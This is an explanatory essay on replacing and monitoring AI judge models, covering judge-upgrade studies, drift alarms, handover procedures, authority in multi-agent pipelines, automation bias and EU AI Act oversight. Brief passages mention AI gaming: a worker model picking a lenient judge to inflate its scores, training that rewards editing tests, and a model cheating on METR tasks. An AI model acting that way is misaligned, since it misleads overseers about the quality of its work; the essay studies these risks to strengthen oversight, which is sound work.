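Zhang and Yang used this model to test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They took 348 research proposals derived from machine learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026, along with the reviewers' scores and the weaknesses the reviewers had found. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed a pool. Three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, and their successors scored the proposals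 with the same prompt. The main comparisons for two of the upgrades used only 220 proposals from the pool.

The table gives each shift as a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, is 1 if both versions put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank correlation | Top 30% replaced |
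|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Only Gemma became stricter, and its shift on the pool could be due to chance. In two comparisons of commercial models on the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash.

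A funder who supported the top 30% of proposals would have replaced 37% to 59% of the list after these upgrades. Switching between two unrelated rankings would replace about 70%. Some of this turnover is noise, because running the same judge twice changes 24% to 29% of the list for the two Qwen versions. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrades added 12 points to this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Those estimates imply total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%, so the figures for Gemma and Mistral seem to depend on which proposals the analysis includes or how it breaks ties. The upgrades did change the rankings, but the exact percentages are less certain than they appear in the table.

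Gemma's average score shifted only slightly because much larger shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest, which is how a better judge should differ from a worse one. The gap between clean and flawed anchors also grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations. Across the pool, Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that required a new judge to keep the old order would therefore have rejected Gemma 4, the best judge in the experiment.

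Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. The software worked normally, and the judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a team that spot-checked the explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones (8.75 versus 8.0 on average), while its predecessor found more in the clean ones. The judge could apparently still detect differences in quality, but its scores no longer reflected them.

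Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly solved the problem. The standard deviation of the anchor scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old judge. Changing the amount of randomness in the judge's answers made almost no difference. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with planted bugs, the same judge was much more lenient than its predecessor, but its scores didn't collapse. A team therefore has to test the combination of model, prompt and task it plans to use.

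Switching to a different company's model may be even more disruptive. In an exploratory comparison of judges from different families, 40% to 77% of the items in the top 30% changed.

Zhang and Yang's model is also a simplification, because it assumes that both versions of a judge assess each criterion the same way and differ only in how they combine the assessments. They had another language model compare the old and new explanations for proposals whose scores had changed by at least a point. The explanations were the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. The newer judges often cited different defects, although no person checked these classifications.

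### Why the same facts did not restore the old scores

A newer judge might give different scores because it knows more. It may have seen the published version of a paper during training. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If knowledge explained the difference in scores, giving both versions the same information should remove it.

Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract neutral facts about each proposal, such as its method and datasets, and gave the same facts to the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma. Across 128 proposals, the gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). General facts about the research field, which contained nothing about the proposal itself, narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17. Adding text therefore seems to have mattered more than the content of that text.

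In the model, new facts can change the assessments z(x), but they don't restore the old weights, offset or conversion. Two judges with the same information can still disagree about how much a weakness matters.

This was a weak test of the knowledge explanation. The facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified, and in Zhang and Yang's example they mostly repeat what the proposal already says. Lists of defects covered about 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but the effect didn't appear in a planned repeat with Mistral. Nobody has tried evidence written by experts, so the results are stronger evidence against a shortage of basic facts than against a difference in expertise.

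The upgrade also made the judge less easily swayed by irrelevant criticism. When Zhang and Yang attached a list of another proposal's defects to a clean proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered the clean proposal's score by an average of 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by 0.30.

### A check before the new judge takes over

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on labelled anchors before it scores anything that matters. The team looks for the three failures in this order:

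| Failure | Sign on the anchors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half of the scores are the same, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Changed order | The old and new judges agree on the ranking less than either agrees with its own rerun | Rescore the outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Shifted origin | More than 10% of outputs change sides at the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

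The first row needs both signs because the gap between clean and flawed anchors is hard to measure in a judge that has collapsed. When Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the anchors, the 0.30 threshold flagged Mistral-Small 3.2 only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores was a much more reliable sign because it was far above one half.

To calibrate, the team fits a function that converts old scores into new ones. The function preserves the order of the scores, so it helps with averages and pass marks but can't change which outputs rank highest. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 33% of pool proposals switched between passing and failing at a pass mark of 6, and calibration reduced this to 19%. For Gemma, every conversion fitted on the anchors predicted the new scores less well than the unconverted old scores did.

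Even a linear conversion fitted on the whole pool reduced the spread of the gaps between old and new scores by less than 8% for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, much of that spread was probably noise, because the gaps for individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 between runs. For Gemma, the correlation was 0.81, which is stronger evidence of real changes in judgement that a single formula can't correct.

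Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention, wrote them down after they had data from the open-weight judges, and then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. Both times the rule called for calibration, and the data supported this. But these tests used only the rules for a collapse and for the pass mark, not the ranking rule. On the anchors, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, and 0.89 and 0.92 with their own reruns, so a team that followed the table in order would have rescored everything. The same rule applies to Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a shift of origin. A team may need a more tolerant rule, such as a limit on how many selections change beyond the usual noise.

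Anchors are also better for identifying the kind of change than for measuring its size. The shift between the GPT versions was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on the pool, and the anchors overstated Gemma's shift. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 24 anchors, deliberately chosen to include clean and flawed ones, are enough for a judge that works normally. They recommend scoring a larger sample when a result is close to a threshold. They acknowledge that three upgrades can't show how common each failure is, and that the check still needs a field test on a replacement they didn't choose.

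### Did the worker get worse, or did the judge change?

A team can run an audit like this only if it knows that a replacement is coming. But suppliers can update a judge without notice, and the team then sees only a change in the scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the worker or the judge caused the change.

The method uses two alarms. For the main alarm, a cheap judge scores every new output and a stronger judge scores a sample, which a method based on prediction-powered inference combines into evidence about quality. The alarm sounds if quality seems to have fallen in any category of task. The second alarm uses an anchor set. At regular intervals, the current strong judge rescores one of the anchors, chosen at random, and the system calculates

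gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

With scores between 0 and 1, the gap is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. A better or worse worker can't affect the gap, because the anchors and their labels never change. If the average gap moves away from its starting value, q, the judge must have changed.

The system measures this evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Its stake starts at 1, and to test for a harsher judge, each rescored anchor multiplies the stake by

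1 + λ(q − gap)

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. A second bet with the opposite sign tests for a more lenient judge. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages q and the bets are fair, so a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Five criteria and two directions make ten stakes, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring continues.

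Suppose the judge's scores all drop by 0.2. The gap falls by 0.1, so with λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1. The stake passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the system rescores one anchor for every five new outputs, this takes 245 new outputs.

Let T_main and T_anchor be the points at which the two alarms sound, or infinity if they never do, and let W be a waiting period. The verdict is then

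- the judge changed, if T_anchor is finite and T_anchor ≤ T_main + W
- the worker got worse, if T_main is finite and T_anchor > T_main + W
- no change, if neither alarm sounds.

When the main alarm sounds, the team waits for W more outputs before attributing it to the worker. If the anchor alarm has already sounded, or sounds during the wait, the team attributes the main alarm to the judge. The wait is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new outputs and can set off the main alarm before the anchor alarm.

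Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries that people had already rated, using two changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt. Each run had 1,200 outputs, with the change after the first 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times. The main configuration used 200 anchors and rescored one anchor for every five outputs.

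| Change to the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient version: runs in which the method blamed the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50: runs in which the method blamed the judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300: runs in which the method blamed the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

When the judge's version changed, the method never attributed the change in scores to the worker. This test is easier than it looks, though, because a more lenient judge can't trigger the main alarm, which responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered the scores of new outputs.

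In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the worker had also become worse. "The judge changed" still counts as correct in those runs, because the main alarm can't be trusted until someone has dealt with the judge. A team that gets this verdict should therefore check the worker again after dealing with the judge. When only the worker became worse, the method detected it in 41 of 60 runs for chatbot answers and 56 of 60 for summaries, and it wrongly reported a change in the judge in two runs of each.

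If there are too few anchors, the method can miss a change in the judge or wrongly attribute it to the worker. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs, the method detected the change of version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially made the judge of chatbot answers much harsher, the method attributed the change to the worker in 98 of 120 runs, because the main alarm sounded long before the anchor alarm.

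Li also tried what he describes as the industry's usual practice, which is to run a z-test on the most recent anchor scores after every new score, with a 5% error rate. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers and 67% of the runs on summaries. The error rate applies to a single test, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every repeat and would reach 75% after 27 independent tests. Li's anchor alarm gave a false alarm in 3% of the runs.

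The method costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and it can be slow. After the change of version, the alarm for chatbot answers took a median of 498 outputs to sound, or about five weeks' worth for a project with 100 patches a week. A project of that size would detect a change sooner by rescoring all of its anchors whenever the supplier announces a new version, and perhaps once a week in case a change goes unannounced. The anchor alarm also combines all topics, so it is less likely to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, security patches.

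### Judges that go out of date without changing

Keeping the old judge avoids all of these shifts, but it isn't always safe, because the worker's output also changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges trained specifically for evaluation. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. In each test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to choose the better one.

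Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges on answers from the weaker group, each with three training methods. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from the stronger group. Part of the decline may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to recognise. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers judged those answers more accurately in every case than judges trained on the weaker models' answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. This is clearer evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers.

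The retrained judges were also nearly as good as the old ones at judging the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better. For two of the three models, training the old judge further on new answers worked about as well as starting again when judging the new answers. Most judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training. The models were small and the tasks had definite answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current judges or for qualities such as maintainability.

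Li's anchor alarm can't detect this kind of decline, because the judge keeps giving the frozen anchors the same scores while it becomes less accurate on new outputs. A team therefore needs to periodically add labelled outputs from its current worker to the anchor set. It should also keep the original anchors, because only they can show whether the judge itself has changed since the start.

### Linking old and new scales

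A team that replaces its judge usually wants to compare new results with old ones. Examination boards have a similar problem when they write a new version of a test, so they often include some questions from the old one. Scores on the shared questions help distinguish a change in the test from a change in the people who took it.

For a judge, the shared items are outputs that both versions score. Suppose the March patches averaged 6.8 under the old judge and the April patches average 7.4 under the new one. If the new judge scores a sample of the March patches 0.5 points higher on average than the old judge did, the agent has improved by only 0.1 points, not 0.6.

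This calculation assumes that the new judge raises the scores of both months' patches by the same amount. The Gemma upgrade would break that assumption, because it lowered the scores of weak proposals and raised those of strong ones. If the April patches are much better than the March ones, the shift measured in March may not apply to them. When the team has kept the old outputs, rescoring all of them with the new judge, or a large random sample, is safer than converting their scores.

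METR (2026) made a comparable change in January when it moved its estimates of AI time horizons to Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks and new software for running them. The tasks are scored pass or fail, so METR changed the set of tests rather than a judge model. It measured many of the same AI models with both versions. With the old version, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth per year. With the new one, it was 131 days, or 6.9-fold growth per year.

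Someone who used the old version for earlier models and the new version for later ones could therefore have mistaken part of this difference for a change in AI progress. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two trends cover slightly different sets of models, and both use the old estimates for the first three. Time horizons are also easier to link than most scores, because each task's difficulty is measured in the time a person needs to complete it. METR (2026) measured or estimated this time for the current set of about 230 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still provides the data, code and results for both versions, so readers can check how much a conclusion depends on the version.

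### A handover procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for replacing a judge, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Freeze the old judge. The team saves the model's weights, or at least its exact version name, along with the prompt and settings. The prompt matters because rewording it changed how Mistral-Small 3.2 scored. Zhang and Yang froze their open-weight judges in this way, but a supplier can alter or withdraw a commercial model, so the team should also save the old judge's scores and explanations. No study has measured how much freezing helps a working team.

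2. Have the standard owner label the anchors. They should include good, bad and ordinary outputs from the task the judge will perform, some of them recent. Zhang and Yang tested the value of choosing the mix deliberately. When they picked eight anchors at random, 62% of the samples couldn't show whether the judge separated clean proposals from flawed ones. No study compared labels from the standard owner with labels from someone else, but these labels decide what counts as a mistake, so the standard owner should at least approve them.

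3. Run both judges in parallel. Each scores the anchors several times, which shows how much its verdicts vary without any upgrade, and then both score a sample of current outputs. With 24 anchors and three runs per judge, the first part takes 144 calls. The old judge's verdicts still count during this period. Researchers have tested parallel scoring on stored outputs, but not during a real handover.

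4. Decide whether to withhold the new judge, rescore with it or calibrate. Zhang and Yang tested parts of the diagnosis on two further pairs of judges, and found that calibration helped with some decisions and not others. The standard owner should also decide how many changed verdicts are acceptable, since no statistical threshold can determine what a wrong verdict costs.

5. Record the version with every score. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes marking each record with the version of the scoring categories and reference documents in force at the time. When a category splits in two, both new categories keep a link to the original, so that the team can still count old and new records together. The revised evaluator enters service only after passing its reliability checks again. Tempest-Walters sets this out in a concept paper and hasn't tested whether it keeps records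 comparable in practice.

6. Keep a way back. The team keeps the old judge available for a fixed period and decides in advance what would make it return, such as a collapse in the spread of scores. Li tested the anchor alarm that could trigger this decision in simulated streams with real judge changes. No study has tested the return itself, and going back won't help if the old judge has become poor at judging the current worker's output.

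### Who should approve the successor

The worker shouldn't approve its own new judge, because it could raise its scores by choosing the more lenient candidate. In the Qwen upgrade, that choice would have raised the average score by a third of a standard deviation without any improvement in the proposals. This can happen without intent, because training can reinforce advice that favours lenient judges just as it can reinforce editing the tests. A worker may also share blind spots with a judge from the same model family and so miss its flaws.

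Choosing a new judge by how often it agrees with the old one causes a different problem, because it rewards the new judge for repeating the old judge's mistakes. If the old judge is right 80% of the time, a perfect new judge agrees with it on only 80% of verdicts, while an exact copy agrees on all of them. Gemma 4 would have done badly on such a test, even though it matched human reviewers better than any other judge in the experiment.

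Comparing each judge only with its predecessor also lets small changes build up. If each new judge reverses a random 5% of its predecessor's pass-or-fail verdicts, every replacement looks safe, with 95% agreement, but after five replacements the current judge agrees with the first on only about 80% of verdicts. Comparing every judge with the same human labels would reveal the accumulated change.

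Both can still provide useful evidence. A worker can point out that a test requires a function name the task never mentioned, and the outgoing judge's scores show which verdicts would change. The standard owner can then ask people to review a random sample of those verdicts without telling them which judge gave which. For pass-or-fail verdicts, exactly one of the two judges is right each time they disagree, so

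gain in accuracy = share of verdicts that differ × (share of these that the new judge gets right − share that the old judge gets right)

If the judges disagree on 12% of patches and the new one is right in 70% of those cases, replacing the old judge raises accuracy by 0.12 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 4.8 percentage points. Having people review the disagreements makes good use of their time, because verdicts on which the judges agree can't show which judge is better. People still need to review some of those shared verdicts, since both judges may be making the same mistakes.

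## Who may set the standard, give the verdict and act on it

When two judges disagree about a patch, people can settle the dispute because everyone knows that people have the final say. Who has the final say is less clear when AI agents assign work to one another and check it. Suppose one agent plans a software project's work, several write patches, a checking agent tests them and a release agent publishes the result. The project's manager sets the standard and keeps the right to approve each release. The checking agent gives verdicts, the release agent acts on them, and an engineer can change either agent's instructions. These powers are clearly divided on paper, but the agents communicate in text, and a message containing the word "approved" looks the same whether or not its writer had the right to approve the release.

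### The rules that developers give their agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training Claude, says Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though users have some protections that operators can't remove.

Claude should treat a party according to the party's role in the conversation, even when the party is an AI model. When one Claude model directs others, as the planning agent might, it acts as their operator or user. Whatever they send back is only information, and the directing model doesn't have to obey any instructions in it. Passing authority down can't increase it, because an operator can give users extra permissions but never more than the operator has.

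OpenAI has a similar arrangement called the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and these levels settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text in a tool's output, an attached file or a quotation has no authority by default, but someone with authority can give it some. For example, a developer could tell the release agent to rely on the checking agent's test results.

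The two companies differ more in how much they leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI ranks instructions by level, while Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. But Anthropic thinks strict rules make the most sense when mistakes are severe or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Approvals of irreversible actions seem to fit that description, so even Anthropic's approach offers a good case for a firm rule about them.

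In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a general framework for designing systems that delegate tasks to AI agents. They argue that a delegator transfers authority and responsibility along with the task, and that someone has to be accountable for the outcome. If software can verify the result, as it can with a formal proof, the delegator doesn't need to trust the agent that produced it. Open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or laborious checking. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, require tighter control than writing a draft.

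Tomašev and colleagues also worry about the "zone of indifference", a term from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, a slight misunderstanding can pass down the chain because no single message looks wrong. They therefore want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous, or to ask a human about them.

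Tomašev and colleagues recommend a steeper "authority gradient" (a larger gap in authority between the delegator and the agent) for irreversible tasks. But they also cite research from aviation and medicine suggesting that steep gradients can stop junior staff from voicing concerns. A project can reduce this tension by limiting what agents may do while making it easy for them to object. For instance, it could let any agent halt a release but not let any agent start one.

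*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises Anthropic for hardly considering communication between agents. This is slightly harsh, since the constitution covers subagents, though only briefly, and Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the more basic objection that the word "constitution" borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, and that Anthropic plays down where the power to shape the model lies. Under either company's rules, users give instructions within limits that the company chose.

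### Who approved the release?

Suppose the checking agent tells the release agent that the tests pass and that the manager has approved version 2.4. The manager may have approved that version. She may have approved version 2.3 before a late change, or replied "looks good" to a summary without meaning to authorise anything. Or the checking agent may have inferred her approval because she didn't object. Only in the first case has anyone approved the release. The checking agent's report isn't itself an approval, because the manager never gave the agent the right to approve releases, and reporting her approval doesn't transfer that right.

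The message therefore makes two kinds of claim. The release agent can normally rely on the checking agent's verdict on the test results, because judging them is the checking agent's job. When the checking agent says the manager approved, it is only reporting the manager's decision.

Anthropic's rules lead to the same conclusion. If the release agent is a Claude model and the checking agent isn't its operator or user, the message is evidence that an approval exists. In a similar case that Anthropic discusses, a user's message contains text that claims to come from the operator. Claude should be wary of giving that text more than user-level trust without verification, but it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By the same reasoning, the release agent can wait because of an unverified report that the manager wants to stop the release, but it shouldn't publish because of an unverified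 report that she approved it. Under OpenAI's rules, the report would have no authority by default if it arrived as a tool's output.

The case is harder if the planning agent relays the approval, because it acts as the release agent's operator or user and its instructions carry weight. But the manager kept the right to approve releases, so the planning agent has no such right to pass on. The release agent can recognise this only if it knows that she kept this right, so she should say so in the release agent's own instructions, which the planning agent can't change.

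Relaying also introduces ordinary mistakes. If each relay garbles 2% of approvals, about 6% are wrong after three relays. Asking the last agent whether it is sure doesn't help much, because it has seen only the previous agent's message.

The manager can avoid these problems by leaving a record that the release agent can check, such as an entry that only her account can create. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a more general method, in which a human owner issues a particular agent an unforgeable digital credential that specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires. For example, Alice might allow her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. For a software release, the credential should also identify the exact version of the code, so nobody can reuse the approval after a late change.

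A valid credential shows that someone with control of the manager's account issued it, but not that the manager examined the code. If she relied entirely on the checking agent's summary, the agent effectively decided to release the code, although she approved the release and is accountable for it.

### An evaluator that advises, blocks or decides

A person may ignore an advisory evaluator's verdict. A blocking evaluator can stop a patch, but a person still has to approve the patches it passes. A deciding evaluator's verdict takes effect without anyone's approval.

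The best argument for an advisory evaluator is that people have information it lacks, such as what a customer was promised last week. Their decisions also supply fresh human labels, which the project needs to correct the evaluator. But advice does little good if people ignore it, as clinicians at Penda Health sometimes did, and can do harm if they follow it without thinking.

A blocking evaluator protects better against a hurried reviewer, because a bad patch has to pass two checks instead of one. But it can also block good work for reasons nobody intended. Many of the tests examined in OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks would have done this. People who face too many wrong blocks will look for ways around them, and whoever can lift a block then effectively decides which work is accepted.

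Letting the evaluator decide is the fastest and cheapest option. It suits work where the check is nearly conclusive, as with a formal proof, and mistakes are easy to undo. When the check is less certain, this arrangement removes the person who might notice that the evaluator's standards have slipped. It also means that a worker in training has to convince only the evaluator.

The right choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches are good. The judge rejects 10% of the good patches and approves 25% of the bad ones, while a human reviewer rejects 5% and approves 20%. Each review costs $20, and each wrong rejection wastes $100 of work. A wrong approval costs $200 in an internal tool and $2,000 in a payment system. Assume for now that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

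| Arrangement | Wrong rejections | Wrong approvals | Human reviews | Cost, internal tool | Cost, payment system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides | 80 | 50 | 0 | $18,000 | $108,000 |
| The judge can block, and a person reviews the rest | 116 | 10 | 770 | $29,000 | $47,000 |
| The judge advises, and the person ignores it | 40 | 40 | 1,000 | $32,000 | $104,000 |
| The judge advises, and the person always follows it | 80 | 50 | 1,000 | $38,000 | $128,000 |

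For the internal tool, the project should let the judge decide. For the payment system, a judge that can block costs less than half as much as any alternative, even though it leads to the most wrong rejections. Letting the judge block becomes cheaper than letting it decide once a wrong approval costs more than $475. Having the judge advise a reviewer who always follows its advice is the worst arrangement in both cases, because the project pays for 1,000 reviews that change nothing.

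Blocking loses most of its advantage if the reviewer trusts the judge too much. Suppose she approves 80% of the bad patches she sees, instead of 20%, because she knows the judge has passed them. Forty bad patches then get through, and the cost for the payment system rises to $107,000, almost the same as if the judge had decided alone.

Having a person reconsider every blocked patch would also cost more than it saves. The judge rejects 230 patches, of which 80 are good. The reviewer would rescue 76 of those, saving $7,600. But the reviews would cost $4,600, and she would also approve 30 of the 150 bad patches, which would cost another $6,000 even for the internal tool. Appeals make more sense when the patch's author has new evidence, such as a test that contradicts the project's instructions.

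If the judge can give a well-calibrated probability that a patch is good, the costs also determine the pass mark. Leaving aside the cost of reviews, the project should approve a patch when

probability that it is good > cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong rejection)

The pass mark is 67% for the internal tool and 95% for the payment system.

### How well people use the final say

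A person with the final say improves the result only if she corrects enough of the evaluator's mistakes without overturning too many of its correct verdicts. Let a be the evaluator's accuracy, k the share of its correct verdicts that she keeps, and c the share of its wrong verdicts that she corrects. Then

final accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gives figures for both k and c. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

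Suppose the suggestions came from a system that was right 90% of the time. In 100 cases, the most experienced radiologists would correct between four and five of its ten mistakes, but they would also replace about 16 of its 90 correct ratings with wrong ones. Their final accuracy would be 79%, lower than the system's alone. By the same calculation, giving them the final say would raise accuracy only if the system were right less than about 72% of the time. For the least experienced radiologists, the threshold is about 49%.

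These figures may not carry over to ordinary practice. Mammogram ratings involve judgement, so some of the "wrong" changes may be reasonable disagreements, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Still, the experiment shows that a project needs to know how often people change correct outputs to wrong ones, as well as how often they correct errors.

People can also give an AI system too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions relative to their own readings. They also counted some evidence twice because they didn't allow for the overlap between the predictions and their readings.

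*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. If this holds for evaluators, human review helps least when the AI judge is already better than the reviewer. Most of these studies used older or specialised systems, so the results for current language models could differ.

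People seem able to catch errors when they have information of their own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some cases, and the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The evidence comes from real decisions rather than an experiment, but it suggests the workers weren't simply deferring to the software.

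A manager who sees only the checking agent's summary has no such information. She could assess a random sample of patches before seeing the agent's verdicts, to learn what it tends to miss. The project could also plant known faults in patches that the agent would pass and count how many she catches. To measure k, the project also needs a sample of correct verdicts, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

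Her ability to catch faults may also decline as she relies on the agent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the difference.

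### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classifies systems that mark students' work or assess job applicants as high-risk, so this requirement can apply to evaluators, though it would normally not apply to one that judges software patches. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

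These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 14 guarantees the ability to overrule a system, but the experiments suggest that people often use it badly. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could reject any suggestion, but most still followed the wrong ones. Warning people about automation bias may help, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. A regulator could reasonably ask for figures on this as evidence that oversight is effective, and a provider could obtain them by planting errors and measuring c and k.

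The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person catches 46% of the wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 71%. They would catch fewer if both started from the system's suggestion, which checking separately doesn't prevent.

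There are reasons besides accuracy to give a person the final say. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want someone who can explain the decision, reconsider it and take responsibility for it, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than the system. But the person can do this only if she has the time and information to reach a different verdict.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

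In June 2026, METR published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the cheated attempts are excluded. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon, well within it or exactly at it, depending on the rule for counting cheating.

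How to score cheating depends on the question. Someone deciding which tasks to give the model should count cheating as failure, because a cheated task leaves them without the work they wanted. Someone studying the model's capabilities might exclude cheated attempts, since they don't show whether it could have succeeded without cheating. METR didn't consider its June figures robust, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The two higher figures therefore reflect the scoring rule more than the model's abilities.

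The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the model on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

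ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between models because it doesn't depend on which company made them. The higher score, from OpenAI's own software, may be a better guide for customers who plan to use that software. OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark, which is true of the higher score but not of the score on the standard harness. Readers who saw different scores could reach very different conclusions about how much room for improvement remained.

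The dispute over the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 was about who could give the verdict. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its model's solutions and required them to agree. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected that outside graders didn't have the organisers' marking guidelines, and that losing one point would have meant a silver medal instead of gold.

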